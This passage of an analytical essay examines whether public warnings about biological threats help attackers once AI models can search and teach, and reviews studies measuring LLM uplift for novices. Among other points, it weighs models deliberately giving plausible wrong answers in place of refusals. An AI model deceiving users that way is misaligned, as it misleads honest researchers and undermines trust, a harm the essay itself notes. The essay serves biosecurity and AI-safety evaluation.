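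The absence of attacks provides almost no evidence about smaller risks, which are the ones that matter for a catastrophe. Suppose one person thinks that publication left the yearly risk from each paper at one in 10,000, and another thinks it raised the risk to one in 1,000. The first would put the chance of 62 years without an attack at 99.4 per cent, and the second at 94 per cent. Someone who began by thinking them equally likely to be right should now be 51 per cent sure that the first is right. Yet if an attack would kill ten million people, the two estimates differ by 9,000 expected deaths a year for each paper.

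The absence of known attacks also doesn't show that withholding protected anyone. No known attack has used the botulinum strain either, even after other laboratories received it. The papers also remain in print, so people who lack the skill to use them today can still find them later.

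## Do attackers still need pointing when AI models can search for them?

In 2001, someone who heard about the mousepox experiment on the news had to find the paper, understand it and work out whether he could use it. Today he could ask an AI model for help with all three. That help could make a public warning either less or more dangerous, depending on what the model does best.

If an AI model can rank possible methods of attack, more attackers will find a dangerous one without any public warning. In the harm model, that raises q₀, the share who choose the method unprompted, towards q₁, the share who choose it after a warning, so the warning attracts fewer additional attackers. An AI model could also teach attackers some of what they need to know, which would raise s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Each attacker whom a warning attracts would then be more dangerous, and a warning that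 no attacker could once have used may become useful to them.

If defences stay the same, the formula is:

extra expected harm from a warning = A × (q₁ − q₀) × s × L

The running example assumed 100 would-be attackers a year and 1,000 deaths from each success. A warning raised the share who chose the method from 2 to 6 per cent, and each attacker who chose it had a 3 per cent chance of success. Suppose AI search raises the share who choose the method without a warning from 2 to 5 per cent, and AI teaching raises the chance of success from 3 to 12 per cent.

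| | Deaths a year without a warning | Extra deaths from a warning | Cut in attackers' success that makes the warning break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 120 | Two thirds |
| AI searches | 150 | 30 | One sixth |
| AI teaches | 240 | 480 | Two thirds |
| AI does both | 600 | 120 | One sixth |

With these invented figures the two effects cancel, and a warning causes 120 extra deaths with or without AI. But AI raises the death toll tenfold even without a warning, so defenders need a much smaller improvement to make the warning worthwhile. AI's ability to help attackers search is therefore a reason to warn, while its ability to teach them makes a warning more harmful if it comes before defences are ready.

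### Can a model find the danger by itself?

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an early demonstration in a one-hour classroom exercise at MIT. Three groups of students with no scientific training asked chatbots what might cause a pandemic and how someone might obtain it. The chatbots suggested four viruses and gave guidance on acquiring them. The exercise can't show how much the chatbots added, because no group worked without them. The students had also already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics.

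The chatbots had not discovered anything new, since specialists already ranked all four viruses among the most threatening, and one was the laboratory-made bird flu from the dispute of 2011 and 2012. An attacker can therefore learn what an expert warned about without reading the warning, by asking a chatbot trained on it. The same may be true of a company's safety policy and the commentary about it. A threshold as general as Anthropic's adds almost nothing to what is already in the training text, but a detailed threat assessment might add more.

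Soice and colleagues thought the students fell short mainly because the public knows of few viruses that would plausibly cause a pandemic if someone released them. They expected AI to make such viruses widely accessible "as soon as they are credibly identified". On this view, AI makes naming a virus far more dangerous, because a model can supply everything except the name. They published to prompt countermeasures, and thought the risk tolerable because the viruses on the list that an amateur might obtain were unlikely to cause a pandemic, even if released on purpose.

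Urbina and colleagues demonstrated another kind of search in 2022. They took a drug-design model that normally avoids toxic molecules and made it favour them. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review. Nobody made or tested the molecules. The team published the result as a warning and left out the operational details. The review concludes that the work showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but not that the molecules were as toxic as predicted.

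A list that long gives an attacker very little direction. He still has to work out which candidates are real and which he could make, and he has far more to consider than the 200 avenues in the earlier example. An expert who publicly singled out one candidate would therefore save him more time than before.

*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes a more direct test of whether a model can find an unpublished danger. Esvelt ran it shortly before he and his co-authors made their warning about mirror life public. Twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the warning, had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror bacterium. The ten who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as the web averaged 28.5 out of 100 on a marking scheme based on the unpublished report, while the two who used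 only the web averaged 43.5. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36.

Esvelt then questioned the model himself. He tried not to give anything away, but he knew which of its claims to press and which tangents to avoid, and its summary scored 80. A smaller model scored only 5 when he questioned it the same way. He suggested that models pass through four stages, listed below. The right-hand column adds what each stage would mean for naming.

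| Stage | Who can get the danger explained | What a published hint adds to the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | Little, because the model can't develop the hint |
| 2 | An expert who already knows of it | A great deal for other experts |
| 3 | An expert who doesn't know of it | Little for experts, possibly much for novices |
| 4 | Anyone | Little for anyone |

If this is right, AI first makes hints more valuable and later makes them redundant. The experiment is only suggestive, since it covered one danger and twelve people, and Esvelt may have given the model more help than he intended. It was also an unusually hard test, because everyone who wrote the mirror life report had started out sceptical of the danger.

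The models in that test date from 2024. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI used much stronger models to find weaknesses in cryptography that were not publicly known, which looks like the third stage, at least in that subject. Biology may lag behind, because a computer can check many attacks on a cipher, while an idea for a pathogen has to be tested in a laboratory.

A scientist deciding whether to reveal a danger could use the same method to find out how much protection secrecy still gives. If current models already explain the danger to people who have never heard of it, secrecy mostly keeps defenders from learning about it. Esvelt proposed that biologists with private concerns test new models in secure surroundings. Alternatively, one model could question the new model at length while another, trained to recognise a particular secret danger, checks the transcripts. He expected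 that recruiting experts for every new model and keeping such tests secure would be hard.

### What novices can do with a model

Trials of novices have found that models help much more with planning and problem-solving than with laboratory work. In Anthropic's weapons-planning exercise, people scored 63 per cent with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and 25 per cent without a model, but all made critical errors. People using a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42 per cent. Anthropic did not repeat the exercise with Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in its February 2026 report, because it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models when it isn't sure which safeguards they need. The 63 per cent score therefore probably understates what newer models can do.

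Other trials found similar gains on tasks that involved no lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested ten people without scientific backgrounds and 47 with them, on problems that took up to 13 hours. Access to models raised the share of correct answers from about 5 to over 17 per cent. Models working alone often did better than novices who used them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for a virology experiment, compared with people with only the internet.

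The largest published trial in a real laboratory gave a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resembled making a virus, with a harmless one as a stand-in. A random half could use the leading mid-2025 models without the usual filters on their answers, while the rest had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

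Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent, respectively. But AI users got further on average, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They also did better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent), though chance could explain that difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

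| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning exercise, average score | 63% | 25% |
| Biology problems on a computer, correct answers | About 17% | About 5% |
| Core laboratory tasks, people who completed them | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of success, Hong and colleagues would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

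Participants were held back by wrong choices of materials and method as well as by a lack of hands-on skill. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, concentrates on a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA and joining them together. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having requested the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore about 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56).

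Some of the failures therefore came from bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. If all 60 AI users who requested materials had received good advice, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right pieces may also have been better in the laboratory. People connected with SecureBio worked on several of these studies, including the classroom exercise, the mirror life test and the trial on computer problems, so the studies are not fully independent of one another.

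The pooled estimate roughly indicates how much AI has changed s, the attackers' chance of success. In the running example, a 1.4-fold gain would raise s from 3 to 4.2 per cent and increase the extra deaths caused by a warning from 120 to 168. The ends of the plausible range give 89 and 314 extra deaths. AI search would cancel the increase from 120 to 168 if it raised the share of attackers who find the method unprompted from 2 per cent to about 3.1 per cent. Nobody has measured that share, but a search tool would not have to be very good to raise it that far.

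The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find. But they tested models that are now more than a year old, and their participants had only eight weeks and no accomplices. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its own studies novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It has not published the figures, and Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success at growing cells.

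### What a refusal gives away

When a model declines to discuss a subject, the person who asked learns that the model's developer may consider it dangerous, even though the developer didn't intend to reveal this. A refusal reveals less if the model often refuses harmless questions too, just as a marked redaction reveals less if harmless text is often redacted.

Developers differ widely in what they let their models answer. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, write that some models freely provide high-risk information while others refuse ordinary science. They wrote 542 questions to help developers set more exact limits. In their view, a model should decline 398 of them when an ordinary user asks, though they would make an exception for verified researchers on some of these. It should answer the other 144, which include widely known facts about dangerous subjects.

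More precise refusals are better for science but, like selective redactions, they reveal more about which information is sensitive. Anthropic describes its own refusal criteria on these subjects as "quite broad", so each refusal reveals less.

Even an exact refusal is a weak pointer because the user has to raise the topic first, so it seldom gives them a new idea, though it can confirm a suspicion. The approach of Marshall and colleagues limits the damage further by letting models discuss dangerous subjects in general terms and refuse only the details, so anyone who is refused has already asked for those details. They also maintain a public tracker of how often leading models refuse or answer their questions. Overall rates reveal little about what developers fear, but rates for each narrow topic would come close to a ranked list of those fears.

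*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that plausible but wrong answers were often more effective than outright refusals, because users easily recognise a refusal as a safety measure and may look elsewhere. A developer could therefore hide the signal altogether by having the model give wrong answers. This would resemble silent omission but do more harm to honest users. A vaccine researcher who would have consulted a colleague after a refusal may instead waste months on a false answer or cause an accident. Once people learned that a developer did this, they would also have reason to doubt the model's correct answers.

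### When anyone can download the model

A developer can filter answers only while it controls the model. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are particularly hard to protect against misuse, and that the best of them were four to eight months behind the best closed models. Attackers can therefore expect to have today's search and teaching abilities without filters soon. Early evidence suggests that leaving certain harmful material out of training data, much as Soice and colleagues proposed in 2023, can stop a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving harmless ones. How well this works in practice is still unclear.

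If an attack depends on an ability that only well-guarded models have, attackers have to wait. This changes the earlier case against a warning, which assumed that attackers could respond at once while defenders needed years. The UK AI Security Institute mentions the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when defenders know of or anticipate an ability and when malicious people can use it.

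Defenders can use the buffer only if someone tells them it has begun. If a developer announces that its closed model has crossed a threshold six months before an equally capable open-weight model appears, a defence that takes six months to prepare will be ready in time. If the developer says nothing until the open-weight model appears, attackers will have six months to use it before that defence is ready. For a defence that takes two years, the early announcement shortens the exposed period from 24 months to 18. Patient attackers could also use the announcement to estimate roughly when a model will be available to help them, but they could learn that from any public comparison of open and closed models.

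All this depends on the closed model's safeguards. If they fail, the buffer is shorter than defenders think and may not exist.

### Who could still learn something from a threshold?

State programmes and well-funded teams have the least to learn from seeing a dangerous capability named, because they employ people who can rank dangers themselves. The researchers described in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report had chosen their subjects before they asked Claude for help. A model may speed up such work, but a general mention of chemical and biological weapons won't redirect it.

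A trained biologist working alone is a different case, because a specific hint could matter a great deal to him. He knows enough to question a model well and may lack only the idea. A broad threshold tells him nothing, since he too knows that biological weapons exist. The biologists in Esvelt's experiment had a model that could reason correctly about the danger, but they didn't know what to ask. This is a reason to worry more about detailed threat assessments than about thresholds, and to worry more about trained readers than people usually do in a debate centred on novices.

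Novices with an unguarded model can ask it to rank the dangers, and its answer would be far more specific than any published threshold. They mostly lack the ability to tell good advice from bad and to carry it out. Novices who have only well-guarded models depend more on what they read, but government lists and news reports already name the same fields as the thresholds.

That leaves the person who wants to cause mass harm, has always assumed that biology is beyond him, and hasn't realised that AI might help. A threshold could teach him something about the model, rather than about the weapon, but he has many other chances to learn it. For example, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), published in Axios, reported a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy per cent thought AI either already meaningfully increased the risk of someone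 developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years.
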